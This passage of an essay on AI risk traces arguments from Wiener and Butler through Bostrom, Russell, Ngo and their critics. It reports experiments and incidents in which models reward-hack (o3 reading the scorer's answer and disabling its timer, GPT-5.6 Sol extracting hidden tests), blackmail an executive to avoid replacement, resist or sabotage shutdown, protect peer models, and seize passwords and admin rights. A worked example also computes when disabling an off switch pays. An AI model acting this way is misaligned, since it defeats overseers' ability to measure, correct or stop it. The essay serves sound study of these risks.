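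Arthur Samuel of IBM, the man who had lost to the checkers program, published a refutation of Wiener in Science that September. Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes* reproduces the central passage in shortened form. "A machine is not a genie, it does not work by magic," Samuel wrote. He argued that a machine has no will and that, apart from the occasional malfunction, nothing comes out that was not put in. Any intentions it seems to have are the programmer's, or subsidiary intentions derived from them by rules the programmer wrote.

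Samuel knew that a program could surpass its author. In the abstract of his paper on checkers, he reported that his program had learned to do so in 8 or 10 hours of machine time. He had given it the rules, a sense of direction, and an incomplete list of features whose importance nobody had specified. He presumably saw no contradiction, because he had also written its learning procedure.

Samuel's reply works well against the idea of a demon but does little to answer Wiener's bottle factory example, because the factory has no will, uses no magic and follows its owner's instruction exactly. His phrase about subsidiary intentions even describes how the problem arises. An order to maximize production leads, by rules the programmer wrote, to a warehouse full of bottles that nobody wants. Even if Samuel is right to blame the programmer rather than the machine, the owner still goes bankrupt.

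Samuel held to his view. In the abstract of *Artificial Intelligence*, Samuel (1962) described the field as "neither a myth nor a threat to man". In draft comments on an older paper of Wiener's, Samuel (1981) called Wiener's later worries an almost paranoid obsession and judged them largely unjustified. He had a good case by then, since computers had done a lot of good and people had mostly been able to correct their mistakes. But in the same comments he endorsed Wiener's 1952 remark that machines threaten us only as "a material embodiment of our own stupidities and shortcomings", which is a fair description of the bottle factory. The two men disagreed less about how machines go wrong than about how much harm this could do.

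### Paperclips, gold and a cleaning robot

In a 2003 paper, and again in his book *Superintelligence*, Nick Bostrom imagined a superintelligent version of Wiener's factory, a machine whose only goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. It turns the Earth, and then more and more of space, into paperclip factories. Bostrom deliberately chose a silly goal to argue that a mind could be very skilled at pursuing any goal, however worthless. Real factories stop when they run out of money, customers or legal permission. The thought experiment therefore assumes that the machine is powerful enough to get around these limits, as well as that it has the wrong aim.

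Stuart Russell calls this the King Midas problem, and he gives a mathematical reason why a small omission from a machine's objective can do great damage. Suppose that what people care about depends on a hundred quantities, but the objective includes only ten. A machine that maximizes the objective will often push some of the other ninety to extreme values, because it will give up any amount of them for the slightest gain in the ten. In *Human Compatible* (2019), Russell proposed building machines that are uncertain about what people want and treat human behaviour as evidence about it. Such a machine would have a reason to ask before acting and to let people switch it off, because an attempt to switch it off suggests that it has misunderstood something.

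An invented example shows how a measure can differ from what it is meant to measure. A robot has an hour to clean a room with 100 grams of dirt on the floor. The owner cannot weigh the dirt, so a camera checks the floor afterwards, and the robot gets one point for every gram that is no longer visible.

| Policy | Dirt still visible | Dirt under the rug | Score | Dirt removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
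| Vacuum the floor | 20 g | 0 g | 80 | 80 g |
| Sweep the dirt under the rug | 5 g | 95 g | 95 | 0 g |

The score works well as long as the robot is too clumsy to lift a rug. Then the owner buys a better robot that can lift one. The score rises from 80 to 95, but the amount of dirt removed falls from 80 grams to none. An owner who looks only at scores will think the new robot is an improvement. Training favours whatever behaviour scores higher, so this can happen even if the robot has no wish to deceive anyone and no concept of dirt.

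The owner can respond by lifting the rug on random days and giving a score of zero if there is dirt underneath. If the chance of a check is *p*, sweeping dirt under the rug scores 95 × (1 − *p*) on average, which is less than 80 once *p* is above about 16 percent. Checking one day in six is therefore enough if the robot knows only these two policies. But if it can also push 90 grams behind a wardrobe that nobody ever moves, it scores 90 by doing so, and the checks train it to hide dirt there instead.

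### Would it not know what we meant?

Many people find these stories unconvincing because the machine in them is so stupid. The psychologist Steven Pinker made this objection in *Enlightenment Now* (2018), and the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell made it the following year in the New York Times. To cover the Earth with factories, a machine would have to trade with people, persuade them and outwit them, which would require understanding very well what they want. It would almost certainly realize that the person who ordered paperclips did not want to be turned into them. Pinker added that weighing conflicting aims is a large part of intelligence, so engineers could not build a brilliant machine and forget to include that ability. Mitchell was responding to Russell's example of a machine that is told to reduce carbon dioxide and does so by getting rid of people. She doubted that a machine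 could surpass humans in general intelligence yet lack the common sense needed to interpret such an order.

Language models have since provided some evidence for this objection. Eliezer Yudkowsky co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which has warned about superintelligence for more than two decades. In an older essay, *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes*, he imagined an Outcome Pump, a machine that resets time until a chosen outcome occurs. Its user wishes for his mother to get far away from the middle of a burning building, and the machine throws her out of it. The user also has a Regret Button, and the machine avoids any future in which he presses it. But as he reaches for the button, a burning beam falls and crushes him, so he never presses it and the machine's instructions are satisfied. Yudkowsky concluded that human wishes depend on so many unstated values that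 no list of conditions is safe.

In *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*, Barnett (2023) replied that language models are more or less safe genies. He wrote that GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, generally did what he intended rather than what he literally said. He recalled a 2017 talk in which Nate Soares of MIRI used the scene in *Fantasia* where Mickey Mouse tells a broom to fill a cauldron and the broom floods the room. Soares called this a fairly realistic depiction of AI. Barnett did not expect near-future AI systems to fail dramatically at that task.

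Barnett's main point was that MIRI had expected it to be hard both to write down a goal that captures what people value and to get a machine to pursue it, and that the first problem had turned out to be easier. He argued that GPT-4 comes close to providing such a goal, since anyone can describe an outcome to it, ask whether the outcome is good, and get an answer nearly as sensible as an average person's. Developers could then use a model's judgements as the goal for another system. He did not claim that GPT-4 cares about human values.

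He seems to be right. The stories of the broom and the mother in the burning building are now poor predictions of what a language model would do with an ordinary request.

### Knowing and caring

Long before GPT-4, Rob Bensinger of MIRI had answered the objection in a phrase that Barnett quotes: the genie knows but doesn't care. A superintelligence would know exactly what its makers meant, but knowing what somebody wants doesn't give anyone a motive to provide it. Con artists, for example, understand their victims' wishes very well. MIRI's technical agenda, which Barnett also quotes, has a better example. People who learn that natural selection, the process that made them, "intended" sex for reproduction do not give up contraceptives, because knowing this doesn't change what they want.

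Bensinger also argues that the makers have to set a machine's goal early, when they understand human values imperfectly and the machine barely understands them at all. By the time it understands what goal they should have written, it already has the one they wrote, and that goal may give it no reason to adopt a better one. Barnett reads Bensinger as warning about a machine that cares too much about the exact goal it received, rather than one that disobeys.

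On that reading, Barnett's point still has some force, because a better initial goal would help. But a learned judge may do as well as an ordinary person on ordinary cases and still score some answers oddly, and training searches for whatever the judge scores highly. MIRI's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026) recounts an example from OpenAI's own report. OpenAI was using a reward model, which scores another model's answers during training. The reward model gave higher scores to answers that mentioned goblins and other mischievous creatures than to similar answers without them. The models in training learned to mention creatures, OpenAI used their output to train new models, and several of them came to mention creatures excessively.

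No one at OpenAI had asked for goblins, so they are hard to reconcile with Samuel's principle that nothing comes out that has not been put in. The goblins were arguably in the reward model, but nobody knew about them or put them there on purpose. They were harmless and easy to spot, but a slight preference for answers that sound confident would be much harder to notice.

So Pinker and Mitchell are probably right that a dangerous machine would know what people meant. Whether it would act on that knowledge depends on its training. Companies train their models to act on it, and this usually works. That is a better situation than the one Yudkowsky described with his Outcome Pump. The disagreement now is mostly about whether such training will keep working when models are much more capable.

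### Aims that nobody ordered

Yudkowsky and Soares think it will not. They argue in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) that a badly worded wish is no longer the main problem, because a modern AI model gets its aims from training and not from an order. Many different inner drives could produce the same good behaviour in training, and training does not reveal which of them the model has acquired. The differences appear later, when the model has choices it never had before.

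Yudkowsky and Soares's main analogy is human evolution. Natural selection favoured ancestors who ate energy-rich food, but the drive it produced was a liking for sweet things. For a very long time, following that drive mostly meant eating energy-rich food. Then people invented sucralose, which tastes sweet and provides almost no energy. An outside observer of the whole process would have struggled to predict sucralose. By the same reasoning, a model that companies train to satisfy its users might acquire a drive toward something that merely accompanies satisfied users in training. With enough power, it could get far more of that thing without any users. Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that a superintelligence built with anything like present methods would have strange aims and no use for people, and would kill them.

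The philosopher William MacAskill made perhaps the best argument against the analogy in a short review of the book that September. AI developers are trying to make models that behave well in new situations, whereas evolution was not trying to make creatures that would still care about their genes in a world with sweeteners and contraceptives. Developers also have tools that evolution lacked. They can test a model in a huge variety of settings, including ones designed to bring out the worst in it, correct it in detail throughout training, look inside it to a limited extent, and avoid rewarding a drive for power. Dog breeding might be a closer comparison, since breeders knew nothing about genes yet turned wolves into animals that mostly like people.

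The book's conclusion also requires much more than imperfect aims. A machine with somewhat wrong aims might still accept correction, or stop after getting a modest share of what it seeks. And if capabilities grow gradually, people will see each generation's faults while it is still too weak to do lasting damage. Yudkowsky and Soares's argument is much stronger if capabilities jump suddenly, so that the first machine with a seriously wrong aim is also the first one nobody can stop.

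They can answer that dogs never understood the breeding programme, but a model that can tell when it is being tested may behave well for that reason. Developers also can't test how a model would behave with real power over them without giving it that power. This is a serious difficulty, though it makes a bad outcome possible rather than close to certain. The evolutionary analogy makes it quite plausible that training will produce some aims nobody intended, and the goblins are a small example. It gives much less reason to think that the mismatch must be large, permanent and fatal.

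### Cheating by models that know better

Reward hacking offers the most direct evidence on whether a model acts on what it knows people want. Ignorance could explain the older cases, such as a program OpenAI trained in 2016 to play the boat-racing game CoastRunners. The program scored highly by circling to hit the same targets repeatedly instead of finishing the race, but it had no concept of a race. A language model knows what a race is, so ignorance is no longer a good explanation when it cheats.

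METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) examined this in several models, chiefly OpenAI's o3, released that spring. METR gave them programming and AI research tasks that it had first tried on people to make sure the instructions were clear. In one task, o3 had to write a program to do a calculation as fast as possible. It wrote one that searched the computer's memory for the correct answer, which the scoring system had already worked out, and returned that. The program also disabled a step that the scorer needed to measure the time properly, and the scorer recorded it as almost infinitely fast.

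METR found such behaviour in 0.7 percent of o3's runs on a broad set of tasks called HCAST. On the harder research tasks in RE-Bench, it was more than 43 times as common, or roughly 30 percent of runs, and on one of those tasks o3 cheated in every run. METR suggests that this may be because the model could read the whole scoring program in RE-Bench, which made cheating both easier and a more obvious option. The true rates may be higher, because METR's two detection methods, checking suspiciously high scores and having another model read the transcripts, each missed cases that the other caught.

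METR then asked o3 ten times whether its plan for the fast program was in line with the user's intention, and o3 answered no every time. On some other tasks o3 reliably answered yes, so part of what METR counted as cheating may be honest confusion about the rules. But the ten answers are close to what Bensinger described, where a model can say what the user wanted while doing something else.

Instructions not to cheat made little difference to o3. For one task, METR added various instructions to the prompt, ran each version 20 times, and counted how often o3's first response contained a plan to cheat. According to MIRI, which reprints the results, the rate was 80 percent with the original prompt and 95 percent when METR asked for only the methods that the task's designer likely intended. The increase is only three runs and could easily be chance, but there is no sign that the request helped.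 When METR presented the task as part of scientific research with real consequences, o3 still planned to cheat in 14 of 20 runs. METR admits that this scenario was somewhat contrived and that o3 could probably detect this.

The human comparison is striking. METR paid people more for better scores on its tasks, and it knows of only one who cheated in the way the models did. (People had easier ways to cheat, such as starting the clock late, and a few used them.)

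A more innocent interpretation, which METR considers possible, is that a model might treat a test as a puzzle in which any trick is allowed, much as a person who is honest at work might bluff at poker. METR also points out that o3 received no reward for its scores in these tests, so the habit must have come from training, where similar tricks had presumably been rewarded. This habit is a narrow aim that nobody intended. METR found the cheating itself annoying rather than dangerous, because o3 announced what it was doing and the programs usually failed in obvious ways. Nothing in these runs suggests that o3 was pursuing a larger goal across tasks, as a paperclip maximizer would.

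### When cheating spoils the measurement

A year later the problem had grown enough to interfere with METR's main measurement. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* explains that METR gives a model more than 100 coding tasks, which take people from a few minutes to a whole day, and estimates the length of task the model can complete half the time. In June 2026, a few weeks before copies of GPT-5.6 Sol took part in the Hugging Face break-in, METR (2026) tried to measure that model and detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same software. In one task the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. In another, its intermediate submissions contained hidden code that would reveal the secret tests.

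METR had to decide how to count those runs, and the result depended almost entirely on the decision.

| How METR counted the cheating runs | Estimated task length | 95 percent confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures (its usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | more than 270 hours | not given |

None of these is clearly right. A run in which the model cheated doesn't show whether it could have done the task honestly, so counting it as a failure may understate the model's ability, while counting it as a success gives credit for work the model did not do. Leaving it out removed all the data for several of the long tasks that matter most, which is why the upper limit in the second row is more than five years of full-time work. METR considers none of the three figures robust. Based on other test scores and the general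 trend, it judged that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far ahead of its rivals. METR also thinks that the wording of the tasks affects how much a model cheats, so the wording may partly explain the high rate.

OpenAI had the right to review METR's text before publication. METR says that the review was for confidential information and that METR changed no conclusions as a result, but warns readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

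The three estimates are a problem for anyone who hopes to catch a dangerous machine by measuring it first. Developers use tests like this one to decide which precautions a model needs. If the model gets its score by means other than doing the tasks as intended, they may not know whether it can do a day's work or several weeks' work. Wiener worried about information, but he did not foresee this form of the problem, in which the machine's own behaviour damages the measurement. As with the cleaning robot, this can happen without any intention to mislead.

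METR found some comfort in how open the misbehaviour was. If OpenAI's monitoring can catch a model cheating and concealing its mistakes, it would probably also catch a model that was seeking power. OpenAI had also refrained from training the model on the contents of its written reasoning, which would have given it a reason to hide its intentions there. METR is concerned about later models, because one that cheats much less may have better aims or may have learned what the monitors look for. METR thinks outsiders who test a finished model before release cannot tell which, and would need deep access to the company's internal systems to find out.

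In its 2025 report, METR suggested that when a monitor catches a model cheating in training, developers could reduce this risk by fixing the flaw in the scoring program instead of penalizing the model. For the cleaning robot, this would mean taking away the rug rather than punishing the robot for using it, which would leave it with less reason to discover the wardrobe. METR calls this the harder remedy because somebody has to find and fix every flaw, including flaws in tasks where people can no longer easily tell a clever solution from a trick.

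## The second species: whether a more capable mind would take control

A machine with a wrong aim does little damage if people can overrule it. The claim about power is that people could not overrule a sufficiently capable machine, and the argument for it usually starts with gorillas. A gorilla is far stronger than a person, but whether gorillas survive the next hundred years depends almost entirely on people. Hunting, logging and mining have left both gorilla species critically endangered. Mountain gorillas have recovered from a few hundred in the 1980s to just over a thousand because people decided to protect them, and gorillas had no say in the decline or the recovery. By this argument, if people build machines that surpass them as they surpass gorillas, human survival will depend on what the machines choose.

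Stuart Russell named this the gorilla problem in *Human Compatible*. As a commentary in the Taipei Times (2024) retells it, about 10 million years ago the ancestors of gorillas gave rise, by pure chance, to the line that led to humans, who were physically weaker but cleverer. Russell (2022) argues in *If We Succeed* that intelligence gives people power over other species, and that once they build systems with superhuman intelligence, they will have to keep power forever over things more powerful than themselves. By power he means the ability to achieve one's objectives whatever others want or do. By this definition, a machine could have power over people without hating them or being conscious.

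### Butler, Turing and Good

The comparison predates the computer. In June 1863 *The Press*, a newspaper in Christchurch, New Zealand, printed a letter titled *Darwin Among the Machines* and signed "Cellarius". This was the pen name of Samuel Butler, a young sheep farmer who later became a novelist. Butler asked what sort of creature would succeed man as ruler of the earth, and answered that people were already building it. He argued that machines had developed from the lever to the giant steamship *Great Eastern* much faster than animals evolve, and that usefulness to people had played the part that natural selection plays in nature. He predicted that man would one day be to the machine what the horse and the dog are to man.

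Butler claimed to find this prospect rather pleasant. People mostly treat their animals kindly, he wrote, and machines would treat people kindly because they would need people to feed them, repair them and build new ones. He saw that this need might end if machines learned to reproduce by themselves. Horses are a discouraging precedent, because the United States had more than 20 million horses and mules around 1915 and only about 3 million by 1960, after farmers had bought tractors. At the end of the letter Butler abruptly called for every machine to be destroyed, and added that if this was impossible, our servitude had already begun.

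Butler's letter is partly a joke, but his point about dependence is serious. A machine that wiped out humanity today would soon have no electricity. Before it could do without people, it would need other machines to run the power stations, mines and chip factories.

In a lecture to a Manchester society, *Intelligent machinery, a heretical theory* (1951), Alan Turing referred to Butler's novel *Erewhon* when he said that we should expect the machines to take control. He said they would not die and could sharpen their wits by talking to each other. Wilks (2019), in *Is There Danger Ahead With AI?*, quotes him as saying in a BBC radio talk that May that even if we kept the machines subservient, "for instance by turning off the power at strategic moments", we should feel greatly humbled as a species.

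Turing was unusual among the computer pioneers who spoke in the 1951 BBC series. Allan Jones (2004), in *Five 1951 BBC Broadcasts on Automatic Calculating Machines*, finds repeated reassurances in the transcripts that these machines were not electronic brains. Douglas Hartree, who spoke first, told listeners that a machine blindly carries out what its programmer has thought out. Turing agreed that a machine does only what we order it to do, but saw no reason to assume that we know what the results will be.

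I. J. Good had worked with Turing to break German codes during the war. In *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata*, Good (1959) predicted an "explosion" once machines could design better machines. He thought that whether it led to utopia or the extermination of humanity would depend on how the machines handled the problem, so the important thing was to give them the aim of serving human beings. In his more famous 1965 paper, Good (1966) called the first such machine the last thing people would ever have to invent, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

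That proviso is odd, because a machine docile enough to give honest advice about controlling it is the kind that least needs controlling, and nobody should trust the advice of a machine that isn't docile. Barrat, in *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent*, observes that people who quote the passage usually leave the proviso out. He also found that Good had changed his mind. Good had opened the 1965 paper with the claim that human survival depended on building such a machine early. In a 1998 biographical note, written in the third person, he said he now suspected that "survival" should be "extinction". He compared people to lemmings and thought international competition would make it impossible to stop the machines from taking over.

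### Ngo's four premises

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith's short version of the argument is that advanced AIs would be like a second advanced species on earth, more powerful than humans, and that this is scary. He calls this "very far from airtight logic" but still uses it when he has only two sentences to explain the risk. In *AGI safety from first principles* (2020), Richard Ngo tried to fill in the missing steps with a four-premise version, which he called the "second species" argument. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is an AI that can handle the full range of intellectual tasks. Mark Bailey has since applied Ngo's argument to the Fermi paradox.

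1. People will build AIs that are much better than humans at using general skills to understand the world.
2. Those AIs will be autonomous agents with large, long-term goals, because many kinds of training reward the pursuit of goals, and goals learned on small tasks will sometimes grow in scope.
3. By default the goals will conflict with ours, because human desires are complicated and the tools for shaping an AI's goals are inadequate.
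4. The AIs would then gain control of humanity's future through superior intelligence, technology and coordination.

Ngo was most confident that people will build such AIs, and least confident that the AIs will be agents with large goals. He gave no figures, but as an illustration, if the four premises had probabilities of 90, 60, 70 and 80 percent, each assuming the ones before it, the conclusion would have a probability of about 30 percent. Raising the weakest premise from 60 to 90 percent would increase the conclusion's probability to about 45 percent, and lowering that premise to 10 percent would reduce it to about 5 percent.

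Ngo thought that even a doubtful argument of this kind deserved a lot of work. He borrowed a comparison from Russell, in which people receive a message from space saying that aliens will land within a century. They would prepare even if they doubted the message or didn't know whether the aliens were hostile. But Ngo warned against using this reasoning to justify a major effort if the probability of catastrophe is far below one percent. He thought an estimate that low would probably mean that the argument contained some basic confusion.

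### What the gorillas could not do

Carlsmith sometimes jokes that chimpanzees should be careful about inventing humans, but chimpanzees had no way to be careful. No ape chose which drives humans would have, tested early humans for friendliness, or could have decided not to produce them. Engineers can do these things with AI, however imperfectly, and Ngo concedes that AI development and human evolution are not fully analogous.

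The analogy is also misleading about how people came to dominate gorillas. Our species is roughly 300,000 years old, and for nearly all of that time it posed little threat to gorillas' survival. Even a brilliant person who met a gorilla alone in a forest would be the one in more danger. Humans became powerful because many people shared what they knew and added to it over generations. This is a good objection to the idea that a single very clever computer would automatically rule the world, but it is less reassuring about AIs that companies can copy by the thousand. Ngo expected AIs to improve a great deal by copying themselves and learning from each other. In July 2026, about 1,200 of OpenAI's agents were already pooling their discoveries on a message board.

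### Intelligence is not ambition

The most common objection to the argument is that it treats machines as if they had human motives. Steven Pinker made this objection in *Enlightenment Now*, where he defines intelligence as the ability to find new ways of reaching a goal and points out that the goal has to come from somewhere else. Intelligence and ambition go together in humans because humans evolved by natural selection, which is competitive. Pinker sees no law by which intelligent systems must turn into conquerors. He has also suggested that people who predict this are projecting the psychology of dominant males onto intelligence in general. He remarked that they never seem to imagine an AI that develops along female lines and solves problems without wanting to rule anybody.

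"Don't Fear the Terminator", a 2019 Scientific American article by the neuroscientist Anthony Zador and Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks who then led AI research at Facebook, develops the biological side of this argument. Animals that did not try to survive left no descendants. Among social animals, dominance brought food and mates. Intelligence, like horns, helped animals achieve dominance but did not create the desire for it. An AI has never had to compete in this way, they argue, so it will have no instinct to survive or dominate unless somebody builds one in. LeCun also often cites orangutans, which are highly intelligent but live mostly alone and show little interest in dominating one another.

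This is a good objection to the gorilla analogy on its own, since a machine could resemble us only in intelligence. Ngo accepts part of it. He writes that humans succeeded because of their "relentless drive to survive and thrive" as well as their intelligence, and that his own arguments about AIs' goals may rely too much on the human case.

But the objection was stronger in 2019 than it is now. Language models learn from text written by people, who fear death and compete for status, so a model could reproduce a survival instinct without having evolved one. Even a machine without that instinct might have a reason to avoid being switched off.

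### Why a machine might resist being switched off

In "The Basic AI Drives" (2008), the computer scientist Steve Omohundro considered a robot whose only goal is to play good chess. He argued that without special precautions it would resist being turned off, because it can't win games while it is off, and would try to acquire more computers to help it win. Russell makes the same argument about a robot told to fetch coffee, which it can't do if it has been turned off. In 2012 Nick Bostrom generalized the point to almost any final goal. A machine will usually achieve more of its goal by staying in operation, keeping that goal unchanged, becoming more capable and gaining resources. These are called instrumental goals because the machine pursues them as a means to its final goal.

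An invented example shows when this holds. An agent earns one point for each day it works and cares only about its total. At the end of each day, a switch stops it permanently with probability 0.1. Before it starts, the agent can disable the switch by giving up one point. If it leaves the switch alone, its expected total for a job of *T* days is 1 + 0.9 + 0.9² + … + 0.9^(*T*−1) points, which equals 10 × (1 − 0.9^*T*). If it disables the switch, it gets *T* − 1.

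| Length of the job | Switch left alone | Switch disabled | Better for the agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 1.0 | 0 | Leave it |
| 5 days | 4.1 | 4 | Leave it |
| 6 days | 4.7 | 5 | Disable it |
| 30 days | 9.6 | 29 | Disable it |
| 100 days | 10.0 | 99 | Disable it |

The agent has no fear of death and no wish to dominate, so Pinker's objection does not apply to it. It disables the switch on long jobs because, under its objective, every lost day is a loss and the switch has no value.

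The agent's choice also depends on how likely it is to get caught tampering. Suppose that people stop an agent they catch before it earns anything. On the 30-day job, tampering is then the better choice only if the chance of getting caught is below about 67 percent. A more capable agent would presumably get caught less often, so the same objective could be harmless in a weak machine and dangerous in a strong one.

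### Changing the objective

Several changes to the objective would remove the incentive, but each has a drawback. For example, an agent that cares only about today's point has no reason to touch the switch, which acts after the day's work is done. But it would also be of little use on a long project, because it has no reason to plan for tomorrow.

Designers could also fine the agent for tampering. A fine of 20 points is just enough to deter it on the 30-day job, where disabling the switch would then earn 9 points and leaving it alone would earn 9.6. But on the 100-day job, the agent would still get 79 points by disabling the switch and only 10 by leaving it alone. The fine also covers only the kinds of tampering its designers thought of.

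The designers could instead compensate the agent for being stopped by giving it the points it would have earned on the remaining days. The 30-day job is then worth 30 points with the switch and 29 without it, so the agent leaves the switch alone. Stuart Armstrong, then at Oxford, proposed a scheme of this kind. In "Corrigibility" (2015), Nate Soares, Armstrong and colleagues pointed out that such an agent also has no reason to keep the switch working, or to put one in any new machine it builds. If the compensation is too generous, the agent will try to get itself stopped.

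With the same numbers, Russell's machine, which is unsure what people want, would let them switch it off. Suppose the agent believes that people would stop it only if further work would do harm, in which case each extra day would lose it a point. On the 30-day job it still expects 9.6 points with the switch, but about −10.8 without it, so it would refuse to disable the switch even if disabling it lost no points. Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Russell and colleagues analysed this in "The Off-Switch Game" (2017). The agent has a reason to defer only while it thinks that people may know something it does not. It loses that reason if it becomes sure of its own judgement, or decides that people press the switch more or less at random.

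In a public exchange with Russell in 2019, LeCun replied that nobody would be stupid enough to give a very powerful machine an open-ended goal without such safeguards, and that engineers would correct mistakes as they appeared. The example supports him to some extent, because the incentive depends on the objective and people can choose a different one, but it also supports Russell, because the simplest objective is dangerous and the obvious repairs are incomplete. Engineers also cannot simply write these terms into a modern model, which gets its aims from training.

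### Does it have to be that kind of agent?

The agent in the example has a fixed goal, knows about the switch, and compares plans by their total results over a long time. Philosophers have questioned how far the example applies to agents in general. In "Instrumental Divergence", J. Dmitri Gallow asked what a perfectly rational agent would tend to do if its desires were chosen at random. He found that it would tend to leave less to chance, keep its desires unchanged and keep more options open. But he found no general tendency for it to preserve itself or acquire resources, and concluded that the argument at best weakly supports Bostrom's fear of catastrophe.

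His result is less surprising than it sounds, because the agent in the example has the goal of earning points that only it can earn, and it earns more the longer it works. An agent whose goal is to have one parcel delivered by noon may have no reason to avoid being switched off at one o'clock, or even at eleven if somebody else will deliver the parcel, and some other goals would give an agent a reason to prefer being off.

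Christian Tarsney reached a more mixed conclusion in "Will Artificial Agents Pursue Power by Default?" (2025). He thinks there is some truth in the claim that power is useful for most goals, but the claim may have little predictive value because we often cannot tell which option gives an agent more power without knowing its goals. He finds it more useful for agents that have a good chance of absolute or nearly absolute power. The claim may therefore be of little use for predicting how present systems will behave, but more useful for the superintelligent ones that Musk and Russell fear.

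A more basic doubt is whether language models have stable goals at all. A chatbot can play a pirate in one conversation and a tax adviser in the next, and small changes in the wording of a prompt can change what it tries to do. Ngo wrote that existing theories of goal-directed agency do not help predict which goals an AI will have, and that researchers should instead look at the particular abilities an AI would need to pursue goals.

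However, companies are working hard to build systems that behave more like the agent in the example. Customers want an AI that can take on a long project, work around obstacles and finish without help. An AI that forgot its goal whenever it was interrupted would be safer, but few people would buy it. This commercial pressure seems to me too weak to guarantee that companies will build agents with goals on the scale of Ngo's second premise, but strong enough that nobody should assume they won't.

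### Blackmail and shutdown in the laboratory

Researchers have begun to test whether models resist replacement or shutdown. Anthropic's "Agentic Misalignment" (Aengus Lynch and colleagues, June 2025) tested 16 models from several companies in an office job at a fictional firm, with a harmless goal and access to email. In one scenario, the model learned from the emails that an executive planned to replace it that afternoon and was having an affair. In the main version, Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash tried to blackmail him in 96 percent of runs, and models from several other companies did so in about 80 percent. When the scenario contained neither a threat of replacement nor a conflict over goals, the models generally did no harm. Instructions against such behavior reduced the blackmail but did not eliminate it.

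Anthropic acknowledged that the scenario was contrived. It left the model few other ways to save itself and put the compromising information right in front of it. Anthropic also knew of no such case in real use. Claude Opus 4 used blackmail in 55 percent of the runs in which it wrote that it believed the situation was real, compared with 6.5 percent of those in which it wrote that it was probably in a test. This supports the worry that models behave better when they can tell they are being tested.

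In one variation, many models still tried blackmail when the emails stressed that the replacement would share their goals. This result is hard for both sides of the argument to explain. Omohundro's chess robot should accept being replaced by an equally good robot that also aims to win at chess, and LeCun and Zador's machine, which never evolved, should accept any replacement. A likely explanation is that the models were continuing a familiar kind of story, in which a threatened character fights back, though the executive would face the same threat whatever the explanation.

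Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies dangerous AI behaviour, ran a simpler test in 2025. It gave models a series of easy maths problems and told them partway through that their computer was about to shut down. OpenAI's o3 interfered with the shutdown in 79 of 100 runs. When instructed to allow the shutdown, it still interfered in 7 of 100.

Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind re-examined the test that July. They suspected that the models had resisted because the instructions to finish the problems and to allow the shutdown conflicted, and it was unclear which took priority. When they added that the shutdown took priority, every model they tested, including o3, stopped resisting. They concluded that the models had been trying to finish the task and showed no sign of wanting to survive.

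But Omohundro's argument never required a wish to survive, and a model that avoids shutdown to finish its maths problems behaves much like the agent in the table. The re-analysis does show that a single clear sentence can change what the model is trying to do. This is good evidence for LeCun's view that people can fix such problems, at least in current models and when they think of the right sentence beforehand.

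Palisade then tested more models and wordings, and found that ambiguity did not fully explain the resistance. Some models, including xAI's Grok 4, sometimes interfered despite explicit instructions not to, in up to 97 percent of runs. Resistance also varied with how strongly the wording suggested that the model's own survival was at stake.

In "Lessons from a Chimp" (2025), Christopher Summerfield and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute compared research on scheming AI to attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes sign language. The ape researchers wanted to find language, relied heavily on striking anecdotes and read human meanings into what the apes did. Summerfield and colleagues see similar habits in the AI research, and ask for proper control conditions and more careful use of words like "wants". The DeepMind re-analysis is a good example of what such a control can reveal.

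### Follow-ups in 2026

"Teaching Claude Why" (Anthropic, 2026) reported that no Claude model since Haiku 4.5, released in October 2025, had resorted to blackmail in the company's blackmail test. Training that explained why an action was wrong worked better than training on examples of good behaviour alone. Anthropic blamed the original problem largely on internet text that portrays AI as evil and intent on its own survival, which fits the suggestion that the models were continuing a familiar story. The results also support the view that developers can train such behaviour away, although the test is now well known, and a model that recognizes it may behave differently elsewhere.

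Other follow-ups were less encouraging. Palisade put a language model in charge of a robot dog with a shutdown button, and in three of ten trials with the physical robot, the model acted to prevent the shutdown. Yujin Potter and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, found in "Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models" (2026) that models sometimes interfered with the shutdown of a different model without being asked to protect it. Under the payoffs in the table, an agent has no reason to do that, since the other model's survival earns it no points. A more natural explanation, though a guess, is that the models learned solidarity from human writing.

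The largest case outside a designed experiment is the Hugging Face break-in. OpenAI's agents gained passwords, administrator rights and computing power because these helped with their tasks, much as Omohundro predicted in 2008. But they showed little concern for themselves, and some put the group's success ahead of their own. On this evidence, AI agents have seriously pursued resources before showing any consistent wish to survive.

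### From avoiding a switch to taking control

To take over the world, an agent would have to do more than disable its own off switch. It would have to overcome everyone who objected, and greater intelligence does not always win. In his talk "Superintelligence: The Idea That Eats Smart People," Maciej Ceglowski gave the example of Australia's 1932 war on the emus, in which soldiers with machine guns failed to get rid of the birds eating the wheat. The emus escaped without a plan, by scattering and running fast.

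The emu example refutes the idea that the cleverer side wins every contest. But the soldiers gave up after a few weeks because the matter wasn't very important to them, and farmers later did better with bounties and fences. Emus still exist because Australians never badly needed to get rid of them. People would be in a similar position if a superintelligence had other aims and found them only a minor nuisance. But people, unlike emus, could build a rival machine or cut off the power, so the superintelligence would have more reason to deal with them first.

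Ngo says his fourth premise depends on how fast AI develops, how well people can see what their AI systems are doing, how tightly those systems are restricted, and whether companies and governments cooperate. As in Yudkowsky and Soares's argument, a sudden jump in capabilities would be the most dangerous case, while slow progress would give people time to set trusted AIs to watch the others. Even after a sudden jump, a machine would have to solve Butler's problem of who keeps the power stations running. People might run them for a long time without realizing they were working for a machine, since it could pay them through companies it controlled.

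## "Overpopulation on Mars": the objection that the danger is too distant

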